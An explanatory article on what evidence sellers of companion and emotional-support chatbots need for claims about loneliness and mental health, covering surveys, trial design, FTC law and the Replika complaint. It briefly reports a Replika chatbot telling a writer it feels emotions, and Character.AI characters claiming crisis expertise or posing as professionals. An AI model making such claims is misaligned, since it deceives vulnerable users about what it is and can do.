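# Substantiating wellbeing claims made for companion and emotional-support AI

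## Companion AI and the benefits claimed for it

Companion AI is software that holds a continuing conversation with its user in the role of a friend, partner or confidant. Many companies that make it state or imply that talking to it will ease loneliness, lift mood or improve mental health. These are wellbeing claims, and the evidence a seller must hold before making one is called substantiation. Regulators have demanded substantiation from the makers of vitamins and slimming pills for decades. The demand is newer for chatbots and harder to meet, partly because the promised benefit is a feeling, which only the user can report.

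### The products

The San Francisco company Luka launched Replika, probably the best-known companion app, in 2017. It gives each user one named companion, with a face and body on screen, who can be a friend or a romantic partner. Character.AI users choose among characters that other users have written, including romantic partners, mentors and therapists, or write their own by setting a name, a personality and rules of behaviour.

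In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) distinguishes companion apps from ordinary assistants by their empathetic rather than neutral replies, their lack of a particular task, and a design meant to support a long-term bond. Users seem to feel the difference. De Freitas describes a study in which Replika users rated their companion as closer to them than anyone except a family member, and a similar study in which ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below all their human relationships.

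Emotional-support chatbots have a narrower purpose. Products such as Wysa and Woebot (which closed its consumer app in 2025) guide stressed or unhappy users through short exercises, many from cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment for changing habits of thought and behaviour. Some sellers offer these exercises as everyday help with stress, while others target a diagnosed disorder.

Companies sell general assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude mainly for work, study and information, but people also talk to them about personal matters such as break-ups. A company that promises nothing about loneliness has no loneliness claim to substantiate, even if more lonely people talk to its product than to Replika.

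The product's category is a poor guide to how people use it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 US adults who use Character.AI. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when asked to describe their relationship with the chatbot in their own words.

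### How many people use them

User counts give only a rough sense of scale. De Freitas lists over 660 million users for XiaoIce, a Chinese companion chatbot, 28 million active users for Character.AI, 4 million for a similar app called Chai and 2.5 million for Replika. These figures are hard to compare because they do not share a common date and "users" may include people who tried the product once and left.

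Surveys are better evidence, though their results depend on how the questions are worded. Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. One in ten said they ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). The shares were much higher among adults under 30 (20% and 7%) than among those aged 65 and over (2% and 1%) (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

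Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) gives a much higher figure: 27% of US adults who use the internet have significant emotional or social interactions with assistants such as ChatGPT, and a third of those consider the chatbot a friend. The two results need not conflict, because the Elon study excluded adults who are offline and covered a wider range of behaviour, including confiding in the chatbot, asking it about important life decisions and rehearsing difficult situations with it. Many people who do those things would not say in a poll that they use AI "for companionship".

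The figures for teenagers vary even more. In July 2025, the children's media charity Common Sense Media reported in *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) that half of Americans aged 13 to 17 used companions regularly, in addition to the headline figure. It defined AI companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", which included ChatGPT and Claude as well as Replika and Character.AI, according to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025). A few months later, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, asked 1,458 US teenagers of the same ages narrower questions. They found that 64% used chatbots, 16% had used them for casual conversation and 12% had used them for emotional support or advice. The two surveys agree on emotional support, since De Freitas reports that 12% of the Common Sense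 teenagers used companions for emotional or mental health support.

More recent surveys suggest that the habit is now common, at least in its mild forms. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 US children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Of those who used AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, or about a third of the whole sample. Only 5% of all the children would turn to a chatbot first with such a problem, but 14% of those who often felt lonely would. OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reported on a survey of 5,500 school students in the same age range by the JED Foundation, a US mental health charity. Nearly two-thirds used chatbots for schoolwork and also either as companions or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed.

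The polling company Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries outside the United States, and 33% said they had used AI as a companion. Almost half of the Australians with an AI companion rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% of those in Poland, according to Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*.

Estimates of how many American teenagers use companion AI range from one in eight, when the question is about seeking emotional support, to about three in four, when it is about ever having tried something that could count as a companion. These figures don't measure whether the chatbots help.

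### What sellers promise

The mildest promise is company. Replika's website has described the product as "always here to listen and talk". Taken literally, this concerns what the software does, and anyone can check it by opening the app at three in the morning. (What a lonely reader takes the words to imply is another matter.)

A promise to reduce loneliness is a stronger claim, because it requires a change in the user. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, describes a New York pilot programme that gave a chatbot to almost a thousand older people and reported that they became less lonely. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, has argued more loosely that most people want more social connection and that chatbots could help. Promises to relieve stress or lift mood are about as strong, because they describe how a person feels without mentioning any illness.

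The strongest claim is that a product treats a disorder. In 2021 Woebot Health announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had granted "breakthrough device" status to WB001, which the company presented as an eight-week treatment for postpartum depression. That status speeds up the agency's review of a promising product but does not give the company permission to sell it. The company's claim is still specific enough that a trial could show it to be false, because it names an illness, a group of patients and a length of treatment.

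### Measuring loneliness and low mood

Testing any claim that companion AI does more than provide company requires a numerical measure of how lonely or depressed someone is. Loneliness has two quite different measures, and a lot of confusion about companion AI comes from using one in place of the other.

Momentary loneliness is how lonely a person feels right now. Researchers usually measure it with a question or two, for instance by asking the person to move a slider between 0 and 100. Lasting loneliness is how lonely a person generally feels over weeks or months. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire, and the standard one is the UCLA Loneliness Scale. The full version has 20 questions about how often the respondent feels, for example, left out or close to other people. Each answer is scored from 1 to 4, and the scoring is reversed for positively worded questions so that a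 higher total means a lonelier person.

Large surveys often use a three-question version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale. Respondents say how often they lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated. Each answer scores 1 point for "hardly ever", 2 for "some of the time" or 3 for "often". Someone who often lacks companionship, sometimes feels left out and hardly ever feels isolated scores 3 + 2 + 1 = 6.

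Suppose a man rates his loneliness at 80 out of 100 every evening, talks to a chatbot for half an hour, and then rates it at 60. By the next evening he is back at 80. His momentary loneliness falls each time, and the relief is real, but his UCLA loneliness score may not have changed after three months. A similar pattern may occur in practice, since De Freitas describes relief that recurs over a week of daily use but does not build up.

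Researchers mostly measure depression and anxiety with two short symptom questionnaires, the PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire) and the GAD-7 (Generalised Anxiety Disorder scale). Respondents mark how often each symptom has bothered them over the previous two weeks, from "not at all" (0 points) to "nearly every day" (3 points).

| Questionnaire | Measures | Questions | Range | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
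| UCLA Loneliness Scale, version 3 | Lasting loneliness | 20 | 20–80 | Higher is lonelier; no official cut-off |
| UCLA, short version | Lasting loneliness | 3 | 3–9 | Many researchers count 6 or more as lonely |
| PHQ-9 | Symptoms of depression | 9 | 0–27 | 5 mild, 10 moderate, 15 moderately severe, 20 severe |
| GAD-7 | Symptoms of anxiety | 7 | 0–21 | 5 mild, 10 moderate, 15 severe |

A high PHQ-9 score suggests depression, but a diagnosis requires a clinician. Loneliness is not an illness, and many lonely people are not depressed, so a lower score on the UCLA Loneliness Scale does not support a claim to treat depression.

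### Trials, control groups and effect size

If a company gives its app to a hundred lonely people and their average loneliness score falls over the following month, the app may not be the cause. People tend to sign up for help when they feel at their worst, and many would have felt better a month later without any help. Some will also give more positive answers because they like the product or know what the researchers hope to hear.

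A randomised controlled trial addresses the first of these problems. Researchers randomly assign people either to use the product or to join a control group for comparison. With enough people, the two groups should start out similar in traits such as cheerfulness and sociability, so a difference between them at the end can be attributed to the product.

How much a trial shows depends heavily on what its control group does. A waiting-list control group gets nothing until the trial ends. An active control group does something that takes similar time and attention but lacks the ingredient being tested. In experiments on companion AI that De Freitas recounts, the comparison activities included keeping a journal, watching YouTube and talking to a task-based assistant. Doing better than a waiting list is easier than doing better than journaling, and it is weaker evidence that companion AI helps.

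Researchers then need a way to express how big the difference is. The usual measure is an effect size called Cohen's d, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the spread of the scores (the standard deviation, roughly how far a typical person sits from the average). Take an invented trial of a companion app:

- Both groups start with an average UCLA score of 50, and the standard deviation is 10.
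- After a month the app group averages 46 and the control group averages 48.
- The effect size is (48 − 46) / 10 = 0.2.

By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. An effect of 0.2 means that about 58% of the app's users end up less lonely than the average person in the control group, compared with 50% if the app had no effect. The control group in the example shows that half of the users' 4-point improvement would have happened without the app. An advertisement based only on the users' scores would attribute all 4 points to the app.

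### Why proof matters, and who can demand it

The people who buy these products may be lonely or ill, which makes it harder for them to cope if a promised benefit doesn't appear. Zhang and colleagues found that Character.AI users with smaller social networks were more likely to name companionship as their main use. In the JED Foundation's survey, students who turned to AI in emotional distress also reported more past suicidal thoughts and attempts, though the data cannot show which came first. The seller's interests may also differ from the buyer's. De Freitas points out that companion apps typically earn money from engagement, so a company might well lose a subscriber if its product ended that person's loneliness. Buyers can't easily judge the product from experience either, because a conversation can be pleasant without having a lasting benefit. Osmonbekov describes an experiment with 12,365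 French adults in which people who held personal conversations with chatbots for four weeks enjoyed them but ended the month lonelier than the control group. Yam (2026), in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, reports that more US adults think chatbots hurt than help people who use them for social and mental health support.

Four kinds of public authority have a say in whether such claims stand:

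- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can investigate and take action against companies whose advertising is deceptive or lacks adequate proof.
- The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including some software, and can require evidence of safety and effectiveness before a company sells one.
- State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the US states, can sue under their own states' consumer-protection laws without waiting for a federal agency.
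- The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, can order a company to stop processing people's personal data and can fine it, as it fined Replika's developer.

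## Working out what an advertisement claims and what proof it needs

Sellers of companion AI rarely state a wellbeing claim in one plain sentence. An app-store page might mention "support", a video advert might show a man eating alone and then laughing at his phone, and the chatbot might tell a user that it can help with her anxiety. Anyone checking the claim has to piece it together first, because the amount of proof a seller needs depends on what it has claimed.

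### From advertisement to testable sentence

The first step is to collect every statement a buyer might see: the product's name, app-store text and screenshots, paid adverts, the website, testimonials, influencer posts and executive interviews. Each copy should have a date, because companies replace adverts quickly and a seller must already have had its evidence when the advert ran.

The collection should also include the chatbot's own replies. These vary between conversations, so one alarming screenshot is weak evidence. It is better to open, say, fifty new accounts, ask the same questions in each ("Are you a therapist?", "Will talking to you make me less lonely?") and count the answers. It is unsettled how far a generated reply counts as advertising, but if a chatbot offers to treat depression in thirty of fifty conversations, the company would find it hard to argue that this was an accident.

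The next task is to find the claims. An express claim is stated directly, such as "reduces loneliness". Readers infer an implied claim from the advert. The FTC identifies both by the net impression, which is what a reasonable consumer takes from the whole advert, including the product name and any charts. The seller's intention doesn't matter, according to *United States*, a summary of the agency's guidance by the consultancy FoodChain ID.

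*It's Not Just for Dietary Supplements Anymore*, by the law firm King & Spalding, cites an example from the same guidance in which a company advertises nasal strips for snoring. Snoring is a main symptom of sleep apnea, a serious breathing disorder, so the FTC would consider the advert deceptive unless the company had evidence that the strips treat apnea or made clear that they don't. Adverts for emotional-support chatbots raise the same problem. Suppose one shows a woman who can't sleep, has lost interest in her friends and feels like a failure. These are all symptoms on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, and many viewers would conclude that the app treats depression even if nobody in the advert mentions it.

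If people disagree about what an advert implies, a survey called a copy test can help. Researchers show the advert to a few hundred people from its intended audience, show another few hundred a version without the disputed passage, and ask both groups what the product does. If 35% of the first group and 10% of the second mention treating depression, the passage accounts for about 25 of the 35 percentage points. The FTC doesn't need a survey when the implication is clear from the advert itself.

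The last step is to rewrite each claim as a sentence that a study could show to be false. The sentence needs a population, an outcome, a comparison and a duration. For example, an invented app's slogan, "Feel less alone in two weeks", could become "Adults who often feel lonely and use the app daily for two weeks will then have lower UCLA loneliness scores than similar adults who do not use it."

Most of the choices in that sentence are debatable. The slogan could refer to momentary loneliness, which the UCLA questionnaire does not measure. The slogan makes no explicit comparison, but readers will assume that the app causes the improvement, and testing that requires a control group. A claim to be "as good as therapy" would require a comparison with therapy. If reasonable readers could understand the slogan in two ways, the seller needs evidence for both, because the FTC can treat an advert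 as deceptive even if only one of its reasonable meanings is false.

### The duty to hold evidence first

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in US commerce. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The agency does not have to prove that the seller meant to mislead.

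When a seller aims an advert at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. *Counterfeit Companionship* (Claypool, 2026), a report for the US consumer group Public Citizen, cites a business-school case study of the companion app Replika. The company's internal research had found that heavy users tended to be struggling with problems such as bipolar disorder, emotional trauma or divorce. People in that position may well read a vague promise of support as an offer of treatment.

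A claim can be deceptive even if nobody has shown it to be false. Advertising an objective benefit implies that the seller has grounds for it, so a seller without grounds misleads the buyer. In a 1972 case about Pfizer's sunburn treatment Un-Burn, the FTC dismissed the complaint but established the rule that a seller must have a reasonable basis for a claim before making it. A company that advertises in January and starts its trial in June has broken this rule, even if the trial succeeds.

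What counts as a reasonable basis depends on a set of considerations known as the Pfizer factors. The legal publisher JD Supra counts five in the FTC's current guidance. For an app sold as a way out of loneliness, they point towards fairly strong evidence:

- The type of product. The FTC expects more evidence for products that affect health or safety.
- The type of claim. Buyers can't easily check a promise about lasting loneliness for themselves.
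- The benefit of a truthful claim and the cost of testing it. Excessive demands could keep useful information from buyers. But a trial of an app is cheap beside a drug trial, because the company can recruit online and already records how much people use the product.
- The consequences of a false claim. A buyer loses money, and perhaps also months in which she might have looked for other help.
- The amount of evidence that experts consider reasonable. Psychologists would usually want a controlled comparison.

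### Whether the evidence must be a randomised trial

The FTC requires health claims to be supported by "competent and reliable scientific evidence". According to Covington's *FTC Issues New Guidance on Health-Related Claims* (2023), this means research that experts in the relevant condition have conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods that their profession accepts as reliable. The research must also be sufficient to support the claim in light of all the other relevant evidence. A seller with one favourable study out of five can't rely on it and ignore the other four.

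The FTC explains the standard most fully in its Health Products Compliance Guidance of December 2022, which replaced a 1998 guide for sellers of dietary supplements and covers all health-related products, including apps. In the guidance's most contested sentence, quoted in Kelley Drye's *Misguided*, the FTC says that as a general matter evidence of health benefits "will need to be in the form of randomized, controlled human clinical testing". In 1998 the FTC had called such trials the most reliable evidence but promised to consider every competent form of research.

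The FTC does not require a specific number of trials and cares more about their quality than their quantity, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues New Guidance Regarding Health Products*. The agency also expects results to be statistically significant (unlikely to be due to chance alone) and clinically meaningful (large enough to matter to a patient). A big company could easily meet the first condition and miss the second. In a trial with 5,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of 10, a half-point difference on the 20-to-80 UCLA Loneliness Scale would be statistically significant, but the effect size would be 0.05 and hardly any user would notice it.

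Lawyers who represent advertisers have objected strongly. Kelley Drye, a US law firm, argues that the FTC dropped the flexible part of the old standard and tried to change the law through a guidance document. Another firm, Keller and Heckman, cites a 2015 case between the government and Bayer over a probiotic in *FTC’s Clinical Trial Requirement Threatens Food Claim Rules*. The government's expert had faulted Bayer for lacking a randomised, placebo-controlled, double-blind study of the full product. The court ruled for Bayer because that demand conflicted with the established meaning of competent and reliable scientific evidence.

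The FTC has softened its position a little. At an industry conference in September 2023, it said that not all claims require clinical trials, according to NutraIngredients-USA's *FTC 'clarifies' claims substantiation of Health Products Compliance Guidance* (2023). The guidance still appears to be current, but it lacks the force of law, as Jones Day's *The FTC Overhauls and Expands 25-Year-Old Health Products Advertising Compliance Guide* (2023) notes. Sellers can learn from it what the agency is likely to demand, but a judge may demand less.

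A seller could also argue that loneliness is not an illness, so a promise to reduce it is not a health claim. The argument has some force for a promise of pleasant company. It is weaker for a promise of lasting change, because every objective claim needs a reasonable basis and the Pfizer factors would still apply. The FTC accepts evidence other than randomised trials most readily where such trials are impractical, and researchers have already run randomised trials on chatbots.

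### Lumosity, POM Wonderful and "clinically proven"

Lawyers distinguish between an efficacy claim, such as "reduces loneliness", and an establishment claim, such as "clinically proven to reduce loneliness". How much evidence an efficacy claim needs is open to argument, but a seller who makes an establishment claim must have the proof it mentions. "A Stanford study shows that our app reduces loneliness" requires a real study from Stanford with that result, and methods good enough to support it. A graph or an actor in a white coat can also imply scientific proof. According to Cooley's *FTC Revises Health Products Compliance Guidance* (2023), the FTC generally expects health advertisers to have randomised trials, whether or not their advertisements say "tests show".

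Lumosity is probably the closest precedent for a wellbeing app. Its maker, Lumos Labs, sold subscriptions to brain-training games and suggested that playing a few times a week would improve performance at work and school and protect against memory loss and dementia. It also said scientific studies proved these benefits. The FTC alleged that the company lacked the evidence. In January 2016 Lumos Labs settled for $2 million, with a $50 million judgment suspended because of the company's finances. The settlement also barred it from repeating such claims without randomised, adequately controlled human trials.

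The scientific question was whether getting better at Lumosity's games made people better at anything else. Companion AI raises a similar question about whether momentary relief leads to a change in lasting loneliness. The Lumosity order also covered claims about everyday performance at work and school, which suggests that the FTC may want trials even when a seller doesn't mention disease. But Lumos Labs settled, so no court ruled on the evidence, and the terms bind only that company.

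POM Wonderful, a seller of pomegranate juice, fought its case instead. In 2013 the FTC found that 36 of its adverts and promotional items made false or misleading claims that its products could treat, prevent or reduce the risk of heart disease, prostate cancer or erectile dysfunction. The company had spent more than $35 million on research. But it advertised a 30% reduction in arterial plaque based on a study of 19 patients, and kept doing so after a trial of 289 people found no significant benefit at its end.

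In 2015 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld the FTC's findings against POM but narrowed its order. The FTC had required POM to have at least two randomised trials before making any further claim about disease, and the court let it require only one. The US Constitution gives advertising some protection as free speech, and the court held that the FTC had not justified a blanket demand for a second trial, because one large, well-run trial might be informative enough that buyers should hear about it.

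The POM ruling makes it hard to defend advertising a chatbot as a treatment for depression without a randomised trial. It also makes it equally hard for the FTC to require two such trials in every case. The ruling does not settle how many trials a claim about loneliness needs, because the order dealt with disease claims by a company that had already broken the law.

### The complaint against Replika

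On 28 January 2025, three US advocacy groups, Tech Justice Law Project, Young People's Alliance and Encode, asked the FTC to investigate Luka, the company behind Replika. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People’s Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint*, the groups allege that Luka promises therapeutic and emotional benefits without clinical validation and often misstates scientific research. They also allege that it uses testimonials from people who don't exist and attaches real people's social media handles to make the testimonials look genuine.

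Adam Billen of Encode described the promise as a girlfriend and therapist who will "cure their loneliness and treat their mental illness". This is a campaigner's account of the net impression. To win a case on that basis, the FTC would need to show that reasonable consumers understood the adverts the same way.

Public statements by Luka and its founder illustrate the analysis. Claypool records the first words on Replika's website as "The AI companion who cares. Always here to listen and talk." The founder, Eugenia Kuyda, now an adviser to the company, made two stronger statements in an interview in October 2025. *AI Can't Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One* (Rödder, 2026) reports that she said users can think of Replika as "a therapist, friend and partner all in one", and that a study shows it can "reduce feelings of loneliness and suicidal thoughts". The interview was not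 an advert and took place after the groups had filed their complaint, but Luka would need evidence for the same words if it put them in an advert.

| Wording | Likely meaning to a reader | Sentence to test |
|---|---|---|
| "Always here to listen and talk" | The app replies at any hour | Replika answers messages at all times of day |
| "The AI companion who cares" | The replies are kind, or the software has feelings | None if readers expect only kindness; otherwise a factual claim about the software |
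| "A therapist, friend and partner all in one" | Using it helps as therapy would | Adults with depression who use Replika for eight weeks improve as much on the PHQ-9 as similar adults who see a therapist |
| "Reduce feelings of loneliness and suicidal thoughts" (citing a study) | Scientists have proved both benefits | Lonely adults who use Replika for three months have lower loneliness scores and fewer suicidal thoughts than similar adults who do not |

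Kuyda described the research as a study done with Harvard and published in *Nature*, but she seems to have merged two papers. The finding about suicidal thoughts comes from a survey of student users by researchers whom 404 Media identified as being from Stanford. The Harvard study that Claypool describes found temporary relief from loneliness after 15-minute conversations. Neither paper supports all of the last sentence in the table, so an advert that cited them as proof of that sentence would be open to the groups' charge of misstating research.

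The groups' allegations differ in how easily the FTC could prove them. Fake testimonials need no scientific argument, because the FTC only has to establish whether the customer exists. The allegation about clinical validation depends on what Luka has in its files, which outsiders can't see but the FTC could demand. The complaint also covers design. For example, Chow (2025) reports in *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* that a chatbot sends a blurred "romantic" image, and tapping on it brings up an offer of a paid subscription. This concerns pressure and emotional dependence more than the truth of a wellbeing claim.

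Luka does not appear to have replied publicly to the complaint, and it did not respond to Chow's requests for comment. The FTC does not appear to have taken any public action on the complaint. The agency has no duty to act on such petitions and usually keeps investigations confidential, so the lack of public action is little evidence of the complaint's merits either way. For its 2025 study of companion chatbots, the FTC sought information from seven companies other than Luka.

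Chow doubted at the time that the FTC's new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, would be receptive. Ferguson wrote in 2024 that regulators should not categorize emotional responses as permitted or prohibited. That view is a bigger obstacle to the arguments about emotional dependence than to the advertising allegations, which are a kind the FTC has pursued for decades.

### Testimonials, disclaimers and puffery

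A testimonial can be honest and still mislead. If a company's advert quotes a customer saying "I stopped feeling lonely after a week", the FTC treats her statement as the company's own claim and assumes that readers will expect similar results. The company needs evidence that users typically experience this, or must clearly disclose what they typically do experience. A disclaimer such as "Results may vary" is usually not enough. Collecting more testimonials wouldn't provide the missing evidence, even if all of them were sincere, because people who tried the app and felt no better have little reason to write one.

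Since October 2024, an FTC rule has specifically prohibited testimonials from people who don't exist, and the agency can seek financial penalties for knowing violations. Sellers must also disclose any payment or reward that readers wouldn't expect. In *Shapes Inc*, the US watchdog Truth in Advertising found that one AI chatbot company gave users virtual "gems" for posting adverts on Tumblr, Reddit and X without requiring them to mention the reward.

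Disclaimers such as "not a therapist" are harder to judge. A disclaimer can narrow an overly broad claim, as with the nasal strips, if people notice and understand it. According to JD Supra, the FTC's test is whether the disclosure has an effective impact on a reasonable consumer. A disclaimer can't correct an advert whose main message contradicts it. If the headline is "Your 24-hour AI therapist" and a line of grey text reads "not a substitute for therapy", most readers will believe the headline. "For everyday stress; has not been tested as a treatment for depression" would work better if it appeared beside the promise in the same size type and the rest of the advert were consistent with it.

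The problem is worse when the disclaimer and the promise appear in the same chat window. Futurism reviewed Character.AI and found dozens of chatbots that advertised "expertise" in subjects such as "suicide prevention" and "crisis intervention", with no evidence that an expert had helped to make them. A coalition of consumer and advocacy groups complained to the FTC and state authorities about chatbots posing as mental health professionals, and called the platforms' warnings inconsistent and insufficient (Consumer Federation of America, *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation*, 2025). A general warning at the edge of the screen seems to count for little when the character itself claims to be qualified. Researchers could settle a particular case with a copy test, in which they show people the whole screen and ask whether they think a professional is involved.

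Puffery is the legal term for a boast so vague or exaggerated that no reasonable buyer would treat it as fact. It needs no evidence. "The best friend you'll ever have" is probably puffery, but "reduces loneliness by 30%" is not. "The AI companion who cares" falls somewhere in between. Companies of all kinds say they care, and a reader might expect only a friendly tone.

The Monitor Magazine's *Replika* argues the opposite, that the slogan leads users to believe their companion is sentient. When the magazine's writer asked a Replika about its feelings, it replied "I definitely feel emotions". That reply makes the puffery defence much weaker, because it gives users who read it a specific reason to take "cares" literally. But the claim would then be that the software has feelings, which no loneliness trial could prove or disprove. The slogan becomes a wellbeing claim only when the surrounding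 material suggests that this care will make the user less lonely or less depressed.

### The rules in the UK and the EU

In the United Kingdom, the Advertising Standards Authority applies codes written by industry committees. Companies must hold documentary evidence for an objective claim before they publish it, and for health-related products this may have to include trials on people. They also may not offer treatment for conditions that need medical supervision unless a suitably qualified professional supervises the treatment. The authority generally counts clinical depression as such a condition, so a chatbot maker that offers to treat it without that supervision could break the code even if it has a good trial. The authority can have an advert withdrawn but cannot fine the company. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority, a government body, has been able to fine companies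 up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for misleading practices.

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits advertising that is likely to deceive average consumers and change their buying decisions. Authorities can require a seller to produce evidence for its factual claims. If the seller could have foreseen that a practice was likely to affect people who are especially vulnerable because of age or infirmity, authorities judge it from the viewpoint of an average member of that group. The directive makes an exception for obvious exaggeration, much like the American one for puffery, and bans any false claim that a product can cure an illness. The European Commission is also planning a Digital Fairness Act. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), from the European consumer federation BEUC, proposes that the new law ban addictive design features and the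 use of AI to impersonate licensed professionals.

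## What surveys, reviews and usage data can support

Sellers of companion AI usually back their wellbeing claims with customer surveys, app-store reviews and records of how much people use the product. None of these sources involves random assignment. They are common because they are cheap: a company already has its users' email addresses and activity logs, while a trial requires it to recruit people, give some of them a different activity for comparison, and wait for results. Physical robots cost even more to test. Elizabeth Broadbent, a health psychologist at the University of Auckland, said that academics like her can't afford to hand out hundreds of robots (Demaitre, 2024, *CoBot-I-7 scale study finds that Intuition Robotics’ ElliQ provides companionship*). This helps explain why a manufacturer ran one of the largest studies so far.

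### How a survey of users can mislead

People choose whether to use a companion app, and this self-selection means that users differ from non-users. They may be lonelier, or more determined to feel better. If they recover from a difficult period faster than other lonely people, their determination may be the reason, rather than the app. Sometimes an organisation also helps select the users. In a New York State programme that gives older people companion robots, staff first assess whether a robot would suit the applicant and ask any caregivers for their view, according to WAMC (2023).

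A second problem is that surveys mostly reach people who kept using the product. Suppose 1,000 people download an app, 700 find it useless and delete it, and 240 of the remaining 300 say in a survey that they feel less lonely. The company can report that 80% of respondents feel less lonely, but only 24% of the people who tried the app have said so. Intuition Robotics, which makes a talking tabletop robot for older people called ElliQ, surveyed 40 users for a 2022 impact report. They had volunteered to take part and had lived with the robot for an average of 221 days. None of them disagreed that it made them feel less alone, but anyone who disliked it would probably have returned it by then.

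Reverse causation means that the supposed effect is really the cause. Zhang and colleagues surveyed Character.AI users and found that people who used chatbots more intensively reported higher wellbeing. A seller who quotes that result as evidence of a benefit could have the causation backwards, because people who already feel well may have more energy for an absorbing hobby.

Regression to the mean is harder to spot, because it produces an improvement even when the product does nothing. Loneliness scores go up and down, and people are more likely to download a companion app in a bad month than in a good one. By the next survey, many will have drifted back towards their usual level. The size of this drift is predictable. In an invented example:

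- The average UCLA loneliness score in the population is 40.
- People who join the app score 50 on average when they join.
- The correlation between scores a month apart is 0.7. (A correlation of 1 would mean that people's relative positions never changed, and 0 that the first score was no guide to the second.)
- The expected second score is 40 + 0.7 × (50 − 40) = 47.

On average, people's scores move 30% of the way back to the population mean. The company could therefore truthfully report that its users' loneliness fell by 3 points in a month, even if the app had no effect. With a standard deviation of 10, that is an effect size of 0.3, which is more than many real treatments for loneliness could be expected to produce in a month. The calculation assumes that people joined because their score was high at the time. If their scores had been at 50 for years, the fall would be smaller.

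A control group recruited in the same way should also drop to 47, so comparing the two groups removes the problem. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* (2026) describes a pilot study in which 15 older people became less lonely after repeated sessions with a robot called LOVOT, and notes that the pilot's lack of a control group limits what anyone can conclude from it.

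### The Replika survey and suicidal thoughts

The often-quoted figure that 3% of Replika users say the app halted their suicidal thoughts comes from a survey in late 2021. For *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024), Maples, Cerit and colleagues recruited 1,006 adult students who had used Replika for more than a month. They emailed people from a list of the app's users and gave each participant a $20 gift card for a questionnaire that took 40 to 60 minutes. The article gives no response rate. They surveyed each person only once and had no control group.

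The questionnaire included standard scales for loneliness and social support, and 13 open questions on topics such as the participants' lives, their connection with Replika and what they thought it had done for them. Thirty people wrote, unprompted, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. One called it "solely responsible for me not taking my own life".

These are serious statements, and there is no good reason to dismiss them. But the 3% is hard to interpret because it is a share of all 1,006 participants, most of whom may never have been suicidal. The thirty would be 30% of the suicidal participants if there were 100 of them, but only 10% if there were 300. More than thirty participants may have felt helped, since others may not have thought to mention it. A student whom Replika had made worse might well have quit within the first month and never received the email.

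It is also unclear what helped. At the time, Replika contained conversation scripts written by clinical psychologists, and it referred users who typed words related to suicide to crisis lines. Some of the thirty may have survived because of a crisis line, or a friend they don't mention. Later versions run on different software, so even an effect proven in 2021 might not apply to them.

Maples and colleagues warn that selection bias may have affected their positive findings and call for more research before anyone draws conclusions. They also report less flattering results: 36.7% of participants described no positive outcome, and one felt dependent on Replika for their mental health. (Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI funded the work, as Maples and colleagues added in an *Author Correction* of 2024.)

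People who cite the survey tend to leave out its qualifications. A 2026 review, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, attributes the 3% to "Replika users", without saying that they were students who had used the app for over a month. Replika's founder went further, saying a study shows that the app can reduce suicidal thoughts. The survey supports a much narrower claim: "Of 1,006 adult students who had used Replika for over a month, 30 volunteered that it had kept them from attempting suicide." That is a good reason to run a trial, but it doesn't show whether or how often Replika prevents suicide.

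### The 95% reduction in New York

The New York State Office for the Aging has reported a 95% reduction in loneliness among older people using ElliQ. *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024) reports that the figure comes from 107 people who had the robot for at least 30 days.

The 95% figure is much more likely to be the share of people who reported some improvement than the amount by which loneliness fell. Fortune (2023) described it as a share, while the Office's director told WAMC of a 95% reduction. A reduction that large would leave almost no loneliness. The lowest possible score on the UCLA Loneliness Scale is 20, so a person who started at 50 and lost 95% of the points above that minimum would end at 21.5. A 95% share could mean that each of those users felt only slightly less lonely.

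A survey by ElliQ's manufacturer, Intuition Robotics, had a similar result. Andruszkiewicz (2023) wrote in *The Results Are In*, a post on the company's blog, that ElliQ "reduced loneliness for 95.9% of respondents". The company invited 278 users in several programmes to answer a short questionnaire, the CoBot-I-7, and 173 did. The New York sample of 107 included some of these people and some later users.

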